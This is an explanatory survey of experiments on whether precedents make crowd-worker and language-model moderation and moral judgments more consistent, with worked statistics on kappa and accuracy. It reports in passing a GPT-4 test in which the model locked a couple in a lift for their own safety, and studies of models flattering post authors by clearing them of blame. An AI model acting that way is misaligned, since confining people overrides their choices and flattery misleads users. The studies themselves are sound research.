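# Do past decisions make human and language-model judgments more consistent than rules alone? The experiments

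## Rules, past decisions and how consistency is measured

Many decisions require judgment, such as whether a comment is abusive, whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable, or which of two friends was at fault in a quarrel. Institutions usually try to keep such decisions consistent by writing rules. Online communities publish guidelines, companies that hire annotators write labelling instructions, and AI developers write principles for training their models. Common-law courts, such as those of England and the United States, also rely on a record of earlier decisions. Since 2023, several research groups have tested whether such a record helps people and language models outside the courtroom.

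The experiments share a basic design. In the rules condition, decision-makers get only written rules or guidelines. In the cases condition, they get past cases together with the decision in each. A past case used to decide a new one is called a precedent. The researchers then check how much the decision-makers agree with one another and how often they match a reference decision, which is the outcome the experiment treats as correct, such as what a community's own moderators did with the same comment.

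### How one rule can give two answers

Suppose a bicycle repair forum has one rule, "No personal attacks." A member advises a beginner to oil his brake pads, and someone replies, "Anyone who tells people to oil their brake pads should not own a bicycle."

Ana, a moderator, keeps the reply because it condemns dangerous advice, and she reads the line about owning a bicycle as an ordinary way of calling advice bad. Ben, another moderator, removes it. Only one person in the thread gave that advice, so Ben takes "anyone" to mean him and thinks the reply belittles him in front of a beginner. Ana takes a personal attack to be an attack on someone's character, while Ben includes any remark that demeans an identifiable person. The three-word rule fits both readings, so they can disagree without either being careless.

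Now suppose that last spring the forum's moderators reviewed the comment "Whoever thinks you can weld carbon fibre should stay away from tools", a reply to one particular member, and left it up. Ben now has a reason to change his vote, even if he disagrees with that decision, because the feature that decided his vote, that only one person could be meant, was also present in the earlier comment. But he may find a difference between the two. Perhaps the earlier comment went on to explain why the weld would fail, while the new one explains nothing. If he thinks this matters, the old case no longer settles the new one.

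Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, trace such splits to guidelines that use imprecise words and sometimes conflict with each other, and to community norms that are often unwritten and shift as members come and go. The same problems arise when AI developers write the rules. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a model following the rule "minimize harm" could count only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm as well, and could switch between the two unpredictably. They also describe a conversation in which OpenAI's GPT-4 operated an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. After reading that a deadly virus was spreading in the city, the model locked a couple in the lift for their own safety. When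 the researchers added that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that further confinement would do more harm than good. Because this is one conversation and the facts changed between the two answers, it is better evidence of how much the rule leaves open to interpretation than of how often models change their interpretation.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that better drafting could not remove all doubt about how a rule applies, because nobody who writes a rule can foresee every situation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2025 law-review article by Caputo, explains Hart's view that a general rule has a core of clear applications and a fringe of doubtful ones. "No vehicles in the park" clearly covers a lorry, but it is doubtful whether it covers a child's pedal car. People settle the doubtful cases by deciding them, and each decision makes the meaning of "vehicle" a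 little clearer. If Hart is right, precedents should help mostly at the fringe, and they would do little to improve consistency in an experiment whose cases nearly all sit in the core.

Hart saw that examples leave gaps too. A father who takes off his hat on entering a church, to teach his son what to do, has not told the boy which parts of the performance to copy. Ben's hesitation over the carbon-fibre comment is the same kind of problem. Another remedy is to rewrite the rule until readers stop disagreeing about it. In a test by He and colleagues on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, rewriting the rules significantly reduced disagreement across a panel of interpreters, as did instructions on how to interpret them. So a gain from precedents over one set of rules may partly reflect how good those rules were.

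### Precedent in law

In law a precedent has more force than a helpful example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes the common-law doctrine of stare decisis (standing by things decided), under which a later court must treat certain earlier rulings as correct even when it believes they were mistakes. One justification is that like cases deserve like treatment. The duty applies only when two cases are the same in the relevant respects, and because no two cases are identical, the court has to decide which respects are relevant. It can then follow the precedent or distinguish it by identifying a factual difference that justifies another result, without implying that the first court was wrong. For example, one court might order the recipient of trust property to return it because the trustee had no right to transfer it and the recipient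 paid nothing. A later recipient also paid nothing but has since used the property as security for a loan. The second court may let her keep it because she relied on the gift and would now be worse off without it.

Lawyers distinguish following precedent from arguing by analogy. A precedent on the same facts binds the court. A case that is merely similar lends some weight, depending on how close it is, but the court may still decide the other way. Experiments outside the law blur this distinction. In case law grounding, the procedure that Chen and Zhang test, software retrieves past cases with similar text and a decision-maker picks out those that apply. A lawyer would call many of these analogies, but the experimenters choose whether they are binding.

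According to the encyclopedia entry, treating like cases alike does not by itself justify repeating a wrong decision. Fairness between the parties is a reason to follow an earlier decision when the law allowed more than one acceptable answer, as when someone innocently buys stolen goods and the court must choose between two blameless people. The brake-pad comment looks like such a case. Predictability is another reason to follow earlier decisions, even some poor ones, because people can plan around a settled practice.

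### Proposals to guide AI systems by cases

In 2023, Feng, Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington proposed in *Case Repositories* to use precedent in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They intended this to complement Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on feedback that another model gives based on a written list of principles. They wanted to add a collection of concrete questions, each with a judgment about what kind of answer would be appropriate.

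They worked the plan out for legal advice, using questions from a Reddit forum. One came from the owner of a mobile-game company who sold user data and wanted a legal strategy. In August 2023 they held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, who discussed which of five kinds of reply, from a content-policy warning to a detailed answer with facts, would suit each question and what their choice depended on. For the game company, it depended on factors such as whether children played the games and whether the advertisers also collected data. A language model then wrote variants of the question that differed in one such factor. The advertisers collected no data in one variant, collected it separately in another, and collected and shared it in a third. Members of the public were to judge and improve the variants. The paper does not test whether a model equipped with such a repository decides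 more consistently.

Caputo gives a reason to expect past decisions to help. He argues that judges and language models both extend patterns found in past material (precedents for judges, training data for models), and that both face new situations that several extensions fit equally well. A model given only the word "fairness" fills in the meaning from its training data, in a way that is hard to foresee. If it is also given a set of decisions that people regard as fair, it can look for what those decisions have in common, and the people who chose them can better predict what it will find. Caputo links this to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on analogy, in which people can agree on the outcome of a case without agreeing on the principle behind it.

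This is a prediction, and when Caputo wrote, nobody had yet used the repository to train a language model. He discloses that he later began working with the Washington group. He also thinks cases are not enough by themselves, because someone still has to indicate which features of a case matter, and he recommends combining rules with examples. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) place the Washington work within a wider effort to borrow legal methods, and add that AI systems cannot yet make the complex normative judgments that reasoning from precedent requires. An experiment on comment removal requires less, because the model only has to pick the outcome that a community would pick, regardless of the quality of its reasoning.

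### Three things called consistency

"Consistency" can mean at least three things here, and an experiment may improve one without changing the others.

*Agreement* is how often different decision-makers reach the same decision on the same case. Ana and Ben do not agree in this sense. Measuring agreement requires only several people or models and a shared list of cases.

*Stability* means that one decision-maker gives the same answer when the same case comes up again. People's answers vary with tiredness and mood. Language models' answers vary because developers usually build some randomness into the choice of words, controlled by a setting called temperature. Researchers can measure this variation by sending the same prompt many times. Lowering the temperature makes a model more stable but doesn't improve its judgment.

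*Equal treatment* means that similar cases get the same outcome. This sense of consistency is the closest to the legal maxim and the hardest to measure. A model could keep the brake-pad comment on every run and always remove a comment with the same wording about oiling a tyre. It would be perfectly stable, and five copies of it would agree perfectly, but it would treat like cases differently. To detect this, a researcher needs pairs of cases that are alike, so someone must first decide which differences matter. Courts face the same question when they distinguish a case from a precedent.

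Accuracy, the share of decisions that match the reference decision, is separate from all of these. Moderators who remove every comment agree with each other, never change their decisions and treat all comments alike, but they are right only when the reference decision is removal. Accuracy does affect agreement, however. Two raters who are always right always agree. If each is right on 80% of cases, with two options and independent errors, they agree on 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 for both right, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for both wrong). A rise in agreement may therefore come from a rise in accuracy or from shared mistakes, so experiments need to measure both agreement and accuracy.

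High agreement may also have a drawback. Caputo notes that a single model giving all the feedback would probably be more uniform than a crowd of human reviewers, but that the range of human readings might better represent a rule's edge cases. Accuracy also depends on the reference decisions used to measure it. If those are past moderators' decisions, a decision-maker scores higher for reproducing the moderators' errors.

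### Fleiss' kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs of raters who chose the same option. The trouble with it is that people who guess will also agree some of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, corrects for this. For a case that n raters have judged, with n₁ of them choosing the first option and n₂ the second, the share of agreeing pairs is

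P = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

and with more than two options the top line gets one more term for each. Let P̄ be the average of P over all the cases. Next, count all the votes on all the cases together, and let p₁ and p₂ be the proportions that went to each option. Two raters who voted at random in those proportions would agree with probability Pₑ = p₁² + p₂². Kappa is the agreement above chance as a fraction of the most that is possible above chance:

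κ = (P̄ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

If five raters choose between "keep" and "remove", and half of the votes over the whole set go to each, then Pₑ = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Five raters make ten pairs.

| Split in every case | Agreeing pairs out of 10 | P̄ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 to 1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 to 2 | 4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

With 4 to 1 in every case, κ = (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. That sounds like near-chaos, although a clear majority has formed every time. With 3 to 2 in every case, κ = (0.4 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.2. This is the lowest possible value while the totals stay even, because five people cannot divide more equally over two options. A negative value may look odd, but five people tossing coins would produce some unanimous cases and some 4-to-1 splits by luck, enough to bring kappa to about zero, and a set made up only of 3-to-2 splits falls short even of that.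 (If all the 3-to-2 splits lean the same way, the totals become 60 to 40 and kappa drops a little further, to −0.25.)

A common scale labels kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Its inventors had no evidence for these boundaries, and kappa depends on the number of options and how evenly the ratings are divided among them. For example, if five raters are unanimous on half of the cases and split 4 to 1 on the other half, P̄ is 0.8. If the ratings are evenly divided between two options, kappa is 0.6. If instead every majority is for "keep", 90% of the ratings are "keep", chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to −0.11, although the raters agree as often as before. Content moderation can easily produce such uneven totals, since most comments on many forums break no rule.

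Gwet's AC1 has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently, as 2p₁p₂ for two options, so it does not drop sharply when almost all votes go one way. It gives 0.6 in the example with even totals, the same as kappa, and about 0.76 in the 90-to-10 example.

Accuracy has a similar weakness when one decision is much more common than the other. If moderators removed 20 of 100 comments, a program that keeps everything is 80% accurate but finds none of the 20. Researchers therefore often report precision, recall and F1 as well. Precision is the share of the comments a decision-maker removed that were also removed in the reference decisions. Recall is the share of the comments removed in the reference decisions that the decision-maker also removed. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. A decision-maker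 who removes 25 comments, including 15 of the moderators' 20, has a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.75, an F1 of 0.67 and an accuracy of 85%. The program that keeps everything is only five percentage points less accurate, but its recall is zero, and researchers conventionally set its F1 to zero too.

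## The 2023 experiment with crowd workers and GPT-3.5

Chen and Zhang released the first version of their paper on case law grounding in October 2023, almost two years before they published it. They tested the procedure with crowd workers and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and measured how often the workers agreed with each other and how often they were right. One of the two tasks was to say who was at fault in a quarrel. In the 2025 version they replaced that task with rating how toxic a post is, so only the 2023 version has figures on moral judgment.

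### How case law grounding works

In this procedure, software retrieves past cases that resemble the new one, a person or a model selects those that apply, and a vote among the selected cases decides the outcome.

To find similar past cases, Chen and Zhang used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software ranks past cases by how close their lists are to the new case's list. This takes little computation but is crude, because an embedding mixes together everything in a text. Two quarrels can rank as similar because both happened at a wedding, even if the people in them behaved differently. Chen and Zhang describe refinements, such as letting the decision-maker name the feature that matters and comparing cases on that feature, but their prototype used an off-the-shelf embedding and a standard measure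 of distance.

In the selection step, the decision-maker marks each retrieved case as "precedent" or "doesn't apply". A case is a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision now. It doesn't apply if an important fact differs, so that the reasons for the old decision would not carry over, though the two cases may still deserve the same outcome for different reasons. Decision-makers do not explain their choices, because Chen and Zhang wanted a method quick enough for large numbers of small decisions.

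The majority decision among the selected precedents then becomes the decision on the new case. These precedents are binding, meaning that the decision-maker makes no separate final decision.

Suppose that on the bicycle forum the software retrieves five old comments for the brake-pad reply, three that the moderators kept and two that they removed. Ana marks two of the kept comments as precedents, so her vote is 2 to 0 for keeping the reply. Ben marks the carbon-fibre comment, another kept comment, and a removed comment that told a beginner to sell his tools, so his vote is 2 to 1 for keeping. Ben himself would have removed the reply, but his own opinion does not count. He and Ana agree on the outcome, although they chose partly different precedents.

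Chen and Zhang define a precedent as a past case that should be decided the same way as the new one. Taken literally, this is circular, because a worker would need to know how to decide the new case before selecting precedents, and could then pick whichever past cases support that verdict. The workers do not seem to have done this consistently. Chen and Zhang also asked each of them for a personal verdict, and it matched the community's decision less often than the vote of their precedents did.

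### The two tasks

Both tasks come from Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums. On the forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict with a friend, relative or colleague and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers reply with a verdict and an argument, and votes on the replies decide the forum's verdict. Chen and Zhang took posts and verdicts from a public dataset that Elle O'Brien compiled in 2020. They kept only posts with the verdict "asshole" or "not the asshole", which excluded those where the forum blamed everybody or nobody. They also cut long posts to ten sentences, so the workers sometimes judged a shorter version of the story than the forum had. In the rules condition, workers read the forum's guidance on how to judge.

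In the other task, workers decided whether to keep or remove a Reddit comment. The comments came from NormVio, a dataset by Chan Young Park and colleagues. Moderators had either removed each comment for breaking a rule of their forum or left it up, and their decision served as the reference. In the rules condition, workers saw the written rules of the comment's forum, which Casey Fiesler and colleagues had collected. Forums differ a lot in what they forbid, so workers could not rely on a general idea of rudeness. One forum might remove a comment for being off topic, and another for being opinionated.

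### Cases on which similar precedents mislead

Chen and Zhang worried that a random sample of test cases would contain many easy ones, in which the most similar past cases already point to the right answer and no judgment is needed. So they selected harder cases using a nearest-neighbour baseline, which copies the majority decision of the most similar past cases. They ran it once with only the closest case and once with the closest ten, counting ties as errors. They then chose 48 cases for each task so that neither version got more than half of them right.

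This makes the test hard for precedents. In at least half of the chosen cases, the ten most similar past decisions split evenly or pointed to the wrong answer. A worker who marked everything as a precedent would probably have scored about as low as the baseline, so any score clearly above 50% suggests the workers were telling good precedents from misleading ones.

Because of the filter, the size of a gain on these 48 hard cases does not carry over to a forum's daily traffic, where most cases may be easy for everyone. The filter may also have let in an unusual number of odd reference decisions. When a community's verdict contradicts its verdicts on ten similar posts, the post may differ from them in some subtle way, or a few early voters may have swung the result. Disagreeing with the verdict lowers a worker's accuracy in both situations, but it is a mistake only in the first.

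Chen and Zhang divided the 48 cases for each task into eight groups of six. They recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and required a record of at least 100 approved jobs. Five workers judged each group in each condition, with either rules or past cases shown on the screen. Across the two tasks, 156 people completed the resulting 160 sets of work. Each set paid $8 at a target rate of $16 an hour, so Chen and Zhang expected a tutorial and six decisions to take about half an hour. The workers had no particular tie to the forums whose decisions they were trying to match.

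### Accuracy

On the quarrels, workers with rules matched the forum's verdict 49.6% of the time and workers with past cases 59.2%. On the comments, the figures were 50.8% and 61.7%. Forty workers made six decisions each, or 240 decisions per condition, so workers with past cases made 23 more correct decisions on the quarrels and 26 more on the comments.

Chen and Zhang compared the accuracy of individual workers with a t-test, which checks whether a gap between two averages is larger than chance would usually produce. For moderation p was about 0.027, meaning that if past cases made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up in about 27 of 1,000 such experiments. For the quarrels p was about 0.063, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The two gains are nearly the same size and the experiment was too small to separate them, so the results don't show that precedents help with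 moderation but not with moral judgment. A strict correction for running two tests would lower the threshold to 0.025, which the moderation result would narrowly miss.

The test also doesn't account for chance in which cases were chosen, only in which workers took part. Workers in both conditions judged the same 48 cases, and a different 48 might have produced a different gap.

The workers with rules were right half the time, no better than chance. The filter did not guarantee this result, because Chen and Zhang chose cases that mislead a similarity search, not cases that mislead people reading guidelines. Perhaps outsiders also misjudge the cases that mislead the search. The experiment therefore compares precedents with rules that gave these workers no measurable help. Even with precedents, the workers were wrong about four times in ten.

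### Agreement

The gains in agreement were larger. Each group of five workers judged its own six cases, so Chen and Zhang's medians are presumably taken over the eight groups in each arm. The last column of the table converts Fleiss' kappa into the share of pairs of workers who reached the same decision, which is 0.5 + 0.5κ, assuming half of all the votes went to each option.

| Task | Condition | Accuracy | Median κ | Agreeing pairs, if totals are even |
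|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in a quarrel | Rules | 49.6% | −0.132 | 43% |
| Fault in a quarrel | Cases | 59.2% | 0.131 | 57% |
| Keep or remove | Rules | 50.8% | −0.105 | 45% |
| Keep or remove | Cases | 61.7% | 0.328 | 66% |

The 43% for quarrels under rules is close to the minimum of 40%, which a group would score if its five workers split 3 to 2 on every case. A group would score about 43% if it split 3 to 2 on five of its six cases and 4 to 1 on the sixth. With past cases, the 57% for quarrels corresponds to something like three cases at 3 to 2, two at 4 to 1 and one unanimous. The 66% for comments corresponds to something like two cases at 3 to 2, two at 4 to 1 and two unanimous. Precedents moved the workers from near-even splits to a clear majority on half or more of the cases, but left them far from consensus.

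The size of the gain depends somewhat on the assumption that the votes were split evenly. If 70% of the votes had gone to one option, a kappa of 0.328 would mean that 72% of pairs agreed, and a kappa of −0.105 would mean that 54% did. The gain would then be 18 percentage points, compared with about 22 in the table.

Kappa is also noisy when calculated from six cases. Five people tossing coins over six cases would get a kappa of about −0.03 on average, and individual groups would often land 0.1 or more above or below that. So the negative medians under rules are hard to tell from guessing, which fits the 50% accuracy. The 0.328 for moderation with past cases is much harder to explain by chance. Chen and Zhang report no significance test for any of the kappa values.

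The rise in accuracy explains only a small part of the rise in agreement. Two workers who are each right 61.7% of the time and make independent errors would agree on about 53% of cases, but the moderation workers agreed on about 66%. They must have tended to be right on the same comments and wrong on the same comments. The most likely cause is that all five workers chose from the same retrieved list of past cases. Where most of those cases had the same outcome, most selections would produce that outcome, whether or not it matched the moderators' decision. For the quarrels, the same calculation gives 52% agreement, which is closer to the observed 57%.

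### Agreement on which cases or rules applied

Chen and Zhang also measured whether workers agreed on the grounds for their decisions. Workers ticked the rules they had applied in the rules condition and chose precedents in the cases condition. On the quarrels, median kappa was −0.128 for rules and −0.042 for precedents. On the comments, it was −0.097 for rules and −0.067 for precedents. Chen and Zhang point out that agreement was slightly higher for precedents on both tasks, but all four values are no better than chance.

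They give several reasons for the low values. Each worker had to decide how relevant a rule must be before it "applies", and some forums have many more rules than others. Kappa may also be low because it drops when one answer is much more common than the other, and workers probably left most rules unticked.

Still, the finding weakens one argument for the procedure. Chen and Zhang hope that precedents will make decisions easier to check, because someone who objects can see which past cases decided the matter and dispute each one. That works for a single decision, but if another worker would have reached the same outcome from different past cases, the recorded cases reveal little about why the community would decide that way. A judge, by contrast, must explain why the earlier case governs, and lawyers can attack that reason.

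Models can also agree on decisions without agreeing on the grounds for them. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), a study of ethical judgments that did not involve precedents, human annotators agreed with each other on 88% of final labels (κ = 0.755), and the leading models agreed with each other on 91% (κ = 0.815). Most models' labels also closely followed the human majority. But people and models differed in the moral grounds they selected for those labels. The people in that study agreed with each other far more than the crowd workers did, probably because many of the questions were easier.

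### GPT-3.5 in the workers' place

Chen and Zhang gave GPT-3.5 the same 48 cases per task. In the cases condition, the prompt contained the new case, the retrieved past cases, and two example answers taken from the workers' tutorial. The examples showed the model how to compare each past case with the new one, say whether it applies, count the outcomes of those that do, and give a decision. In the rules condition, the example answers went through the rules one at a time and then gave a decision.

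GPT-3.5 matched the forum's verdict on 30 of the 48 quarrels (62.5%) with rules and on 42 (87.5%) with past cases. On the 48 comments, it went from 34 (70.8%) to 45 (93.8%). Both gains were more than twice as large as the workers', and the model did better than the workers in every condition.

These figures measure only accuracy. Chen and Zhang ran each prompt once on one model, so they could not measure how often GPT-3.5 would repeat its answer to a case or agree with other models. They leave it to future work to test whether precedents make models more consistent. All the evidence in this experiment that precedents improve agreement comes from people. The accuracy figures are also imprecise, because with only 48 cases, a score of 87.5% is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 75% to 94%.

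Copying the most similar past decisions gets at most 24 of these 48 cases right, yet GPT-3.5 got 42 and 45 right using retrieved cases of the same kind. It may have sorted apt precedents from misleading ones much better than the workers did, or its answers may have drawn on something besides the precedents. The model wrote its own final decision after tallying the precedents, and the set-up didn't require that decision to follow from the tally, whereas the workers' decisions came straight from the vote.

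Chen and Zhang suggest that the model beat the workers because its training data included text from these forums. All the posts and comments were public on Reddit before the model's training ended. Chen and Zhang do not expect the model to have seen the decisions on these particular cases, but that is a guess, since the verdict on an r/AmItheAsshole post usually appears in the replies beneath it.

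However, memory of particular verdicts cannot easily explain why the model did better with cases than with rules. The same model judged the same posts in both conditions, so if it had recalled the verdicts, it would have scored well with the rules too. Its general familiarity with the forum is a more plausible explanation. A model that has read thousands of these threads may have picked up how the forum tends to judge, and a few posts with their verdicts may bring that out better than a page of guidelines. In that case, the gain would shrink for a community whose discussions were not in the training data, such as a company's private message board. Chen and Zhang's design cannot test this, because both tasks use public Reddit data.

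Chen and Zhang then tried tuning the prompts on the workers' choices. They replaced the two fixed examples with one or two of the other 47 cases, drawn at random, and used the two precedents (or two rules) that the five workers had picked most often as the example answer. They repeated the draw five times. With precedents, accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, but it was already so high that they call the result inconclusive. With rules, accuracy fell. Chen and Zhang suggest that people and models may mean different things when they say that a rule applies, and that the model may cite rules to justify a decision after the fact. A simpler explanation is that the workers agreed so little on which rules applied that the two most popular may have had only a couple of votes each, which would have made the example answers close to random.

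### How much models know of the forum

Later research shows how hard it is to keep a model's knowledge of r/AmItheAsshole out of a test. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), Russo, Nozza and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from July to December 2024. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one as a neutral account without the forum's jargon, then asked the same model three times whether the rewritten text seemed to come from r/AmItheAsshole. The model answered no all three times for only 1,618 posts, or 7.2%.

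A model can recognise the forum's style without remembering a verdict, and GPT-4o-mini may have flagged any story of a family quarrel. But a model that recognises the forum can also imitate it, which would raise its accuracy when measured against the forum's verdicts. Chen and Zhang used posts that were public well before GPT-3.5's training ended, cut some of them short and did not disguise them.

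On the posts that passed their filter, Russo and colleagues compared the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable with how often a model said so when asked repeatedly. The best single models, from OpenAI, were off by 25 percentage points on average, and a panel of several models by 22. The models matched commenters well where commenters were nearly unanimous. Where commenters were almost evenly divided, the gap for OpenAI's models grew to 34 points, and even the best models often gave the same answer repeatedly, usually "acceptable". Precedents ought to be most useful in these divided cases, but a narrow "asshole" verdict is also a poor target for measuring accuracy, and Chen and Zhang's filter did not separate narrow verdicts from clear ones.

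### Later models on r/AmItheAsshole

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and its scores are now of historical interest. Researchers have since tested much newer models on the forum's posts without giving them precedents. Their results show how the models judge these quarrels unaided and how consistent the verdicts are. According to MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) tested seven models on over 10,000 of the forum's dilemmas.

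The same two researchers, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, then did the repeated runs that Chen and Zhang had skipped. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), they gave 2,939 posts from early 2025 to four models: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. They chose recent posts to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training, and they allowed all five of the forum's verdicts, including shared blame and "more information needed". When asked for a verdict three times, GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time on 96.1% of posts, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 86.6%. Pairs of different models agreed much less often, on 63% to 77% of posts.

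They also changed the prompt while leaving the posts unaltered. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions from the user's message into the system prompt (the part of the input that a developer normally writes) changed 22.5%. When they gave the models only the story, without asking for a verdict, 55% of the judgments differed. Models that write out a long chain of reasoning first were not much more consistent, changing 19.4% of their verdicts across these kinds of prompt changes.

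This matters for the comparison of GPT-3.5 with rules and with cases, because the two prompts differed in layout as well as content, and some answers may have changed because of layout alone. However, layout could produce a gain of 25 points only by pushing answers towards the forum's verdict, which random changes would not do. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's figures for prompt changes also probably overstate the problem for Chen and Zhang's two-option task, which left out posts where the forum blamed nobody or everybody. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested prompt changes on equal numbers of each verdict, but in their full set the most stable verdict, that the other person was at fault, made up more than half. In a separate part of their study, edits to the stories changed 54% of the "nobody at fault" verdicts and 9% of the "other person at fault" ones.

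Models may also lean towards the person asking. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test for flattery, Cheng and colleagues found that when the forum had blamed a post's author, models cleared the author in 42% of cases on average, ranging from 18% to 65% across models. A list of past cases in which the forum blamed the author might counteract this, but the researchers did not try one.

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, looked for the same leaning in newer models with a different test. They used posts of the same kind, some of them from O'Brien's dataset. Each model judged every story twice, once as told by its author in the first person and once as a neutral third-person account. The score is the share of stories in which the model found less fault with the author in the first-person version, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 means that the author's voice made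 no difference on balance. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so they did not on balance favour the author for telling the story. Llama 4 Scout, an older open-weight model, scored 0.56.

That finding is evidence about bias more than about stability. A model that changed its verdict on a third of the posts, half in the author's favour and half against, would also score 0.5. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that a change of narrator altered 24.3% of verdicts in the older models, and Isley and colleagues' score would not reveal such changes if they cancelled out. A small change of instructions could also bring the bias back. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more willing to engage with the author's view, its score on 200 posts rose from 0.47 to 0.56.

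Isley and colleagues also asked 200 people, recruited online, whether the people who wrote such posts were in the wrong. Each participant read five posts. For every post, the replies being compared, written by Reddit users or by models, had already blamed the poster. The participants agreed that the poster was in the wrong 61.9% of the time. On posts where both the forum's top comment and a model's answer had blamed the poster, they said that the poster was not in the wrong 27% of the time. Isley and colleagues therefore avoid using Reddit's verdict as the standard of a correct answer. Chen and Zhang did use it, which is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce what a particular community would decide. But some of the crowd workers' errors on the quarrels may have been thoughtful disagreement with the forum, which an accuracy score counts as error.

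## The 2025 experiment with community members and GPT-4 Turbo

The crowd workers in the 2023 experiment didn't know the forums whose decisions they tried to match, and with rules alone they did no better than chance. Chen and Zhang redesigned the experiment before publishing it at the Collective Intelligence conference in August 2025. This time 35 Reddit users judged comments from forums they frequented, and 60 people recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, rated how toxic posts were. GPT-4 Turbo replaced GPT-3.5, and the software retrieved 15 past cases for each new one. Chen and Zhang measured only accuracy, so they didn't test whether the 2023 gain in agreement between workers would recur.

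### Five groups and two tasks

People and the model had to reproduce the decisions of five groups, three of them Reddit forums.

| Group | Task | What the rules condition supplied |
|---|---|---|
| r/Coronavirus | Keep or remove a comment | About 10 forum rules |
| r/Games | Keep or remove a comment | 27 forum rules with detailed descriptions |
| r/AmItheAsshole | Keep or remove a comment | About 10 forum rules |
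| Two groups of raters with different experience of toxic content | Rate a post's toxicity from 1 to 5 | A general list of signs of toxic content |

The 2025 task was to say whether r/AmItheAsshole's moderators had removed a comment under a post about a quarrel, whereas the 2023 task was to say who was at fault in such a quarrel. These questions can have different answers. For example, moderators may remove a reply that calls a woman a selfish brat even though most readers think she behaved badly.

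To find community members, Chen and Zhang showed people a list of forums, including some about video games and Canadian politics, and recruited only those who said they frequented one of the three chosen for the experiment. Regular readers know a forum's tone and topics better than random crowd workers do. But removed comments normally disappear from the page, so regular readers have seen thousands of comments that stayed up and few that were removed. In the cases condition, they could see both kinds.

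For the toxicity task, Chen and Zhang grouped raters by whether they had ever seen posts they considered toxic and whether they had been the target of any. They adapted both questions from the survey that had produced the original ratings, so that the new raters would resemble the people whose ratings they had to match.

### What "kept" and "removed" mean

The moderation decisions came from NormVio, the dataset that Chen and Zhang had also used in 2023. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021) describes how Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues built it. They collected the latest 500 comments by each moderator of the 100,000 most popular forums on Reddit, and kept those that replied to a removed comment and cited a forum rule by its number or exact words. This gave about 20,000 removed comments. For comparison, they added about 32,000 comments on which no moderator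 had acted, up to two for each removal, from the same post and from conversations of similar length.

The removals suit the rules condition well. In each one, a moderator named the written rule they thought the comment broke, so a careful reader of the rules had a fair chance of reaching the same decision. The experiment leaves out removals for which a moderator gave no reason, where unwritten norms may matter more. In a pilot, Park and colleagues found nearly the same mix of violations whether moderators' comments named the rule or left it to be inferred, but that comparison doesn't cover removals without any comment.

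The kept comments are weaker evidence. A moderator may have read and approved such a comment, or may never have seen it, in which case it is no more a precedent than a dispute that was never brought before a judge. Yet Chen and Zhang told GPT-4 Turbo in their prompt that the moderator had judged every past comment and made a decision.

Occasional oversights by moderators should lower accuracy in both conditions, since nothing in a comment's text shows that the moderators missed it. But people who follow only the written rules will also remove comments that moderators routinely allow, a mistake that seeing past decisions can help them avoid. Park and colleagues found that most of the forums' rules go unenforced in practice and that forums differ greatly in how they enforce rules against incivility. Part of the advantage of precedents in this experiment probably comes from showing people these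 enforcement patterns.

NormVio also makes retrieval harder by pairing kept and removed comments from the same posts. These comments often discuss the same subject, so a search for similar text will tend to return both kinds. If the pool of past cases had the dataset's proportions, 15 retrieved cases would include about nine kept and six removed comments on average. A decision-maker who accepted all of them as precedents would usually vote to keep.

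Some violations are hard to see without the conversation around them. Park and colleagues found that harassment and trolling appear later in conversations than spam does, and they suspect that people disguise these forms of abuse to delay the moderators' reaction. Chen and Zhang's prompt includes the comment but not the thread it belongs to. On the bicycle forum, Ben wanted to remove the brake-pad reply because only one person in the thread had given that advice. He could not have known this from the reply alone, whether he was using the rules or the past cases.

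### Whose idea of toxic?

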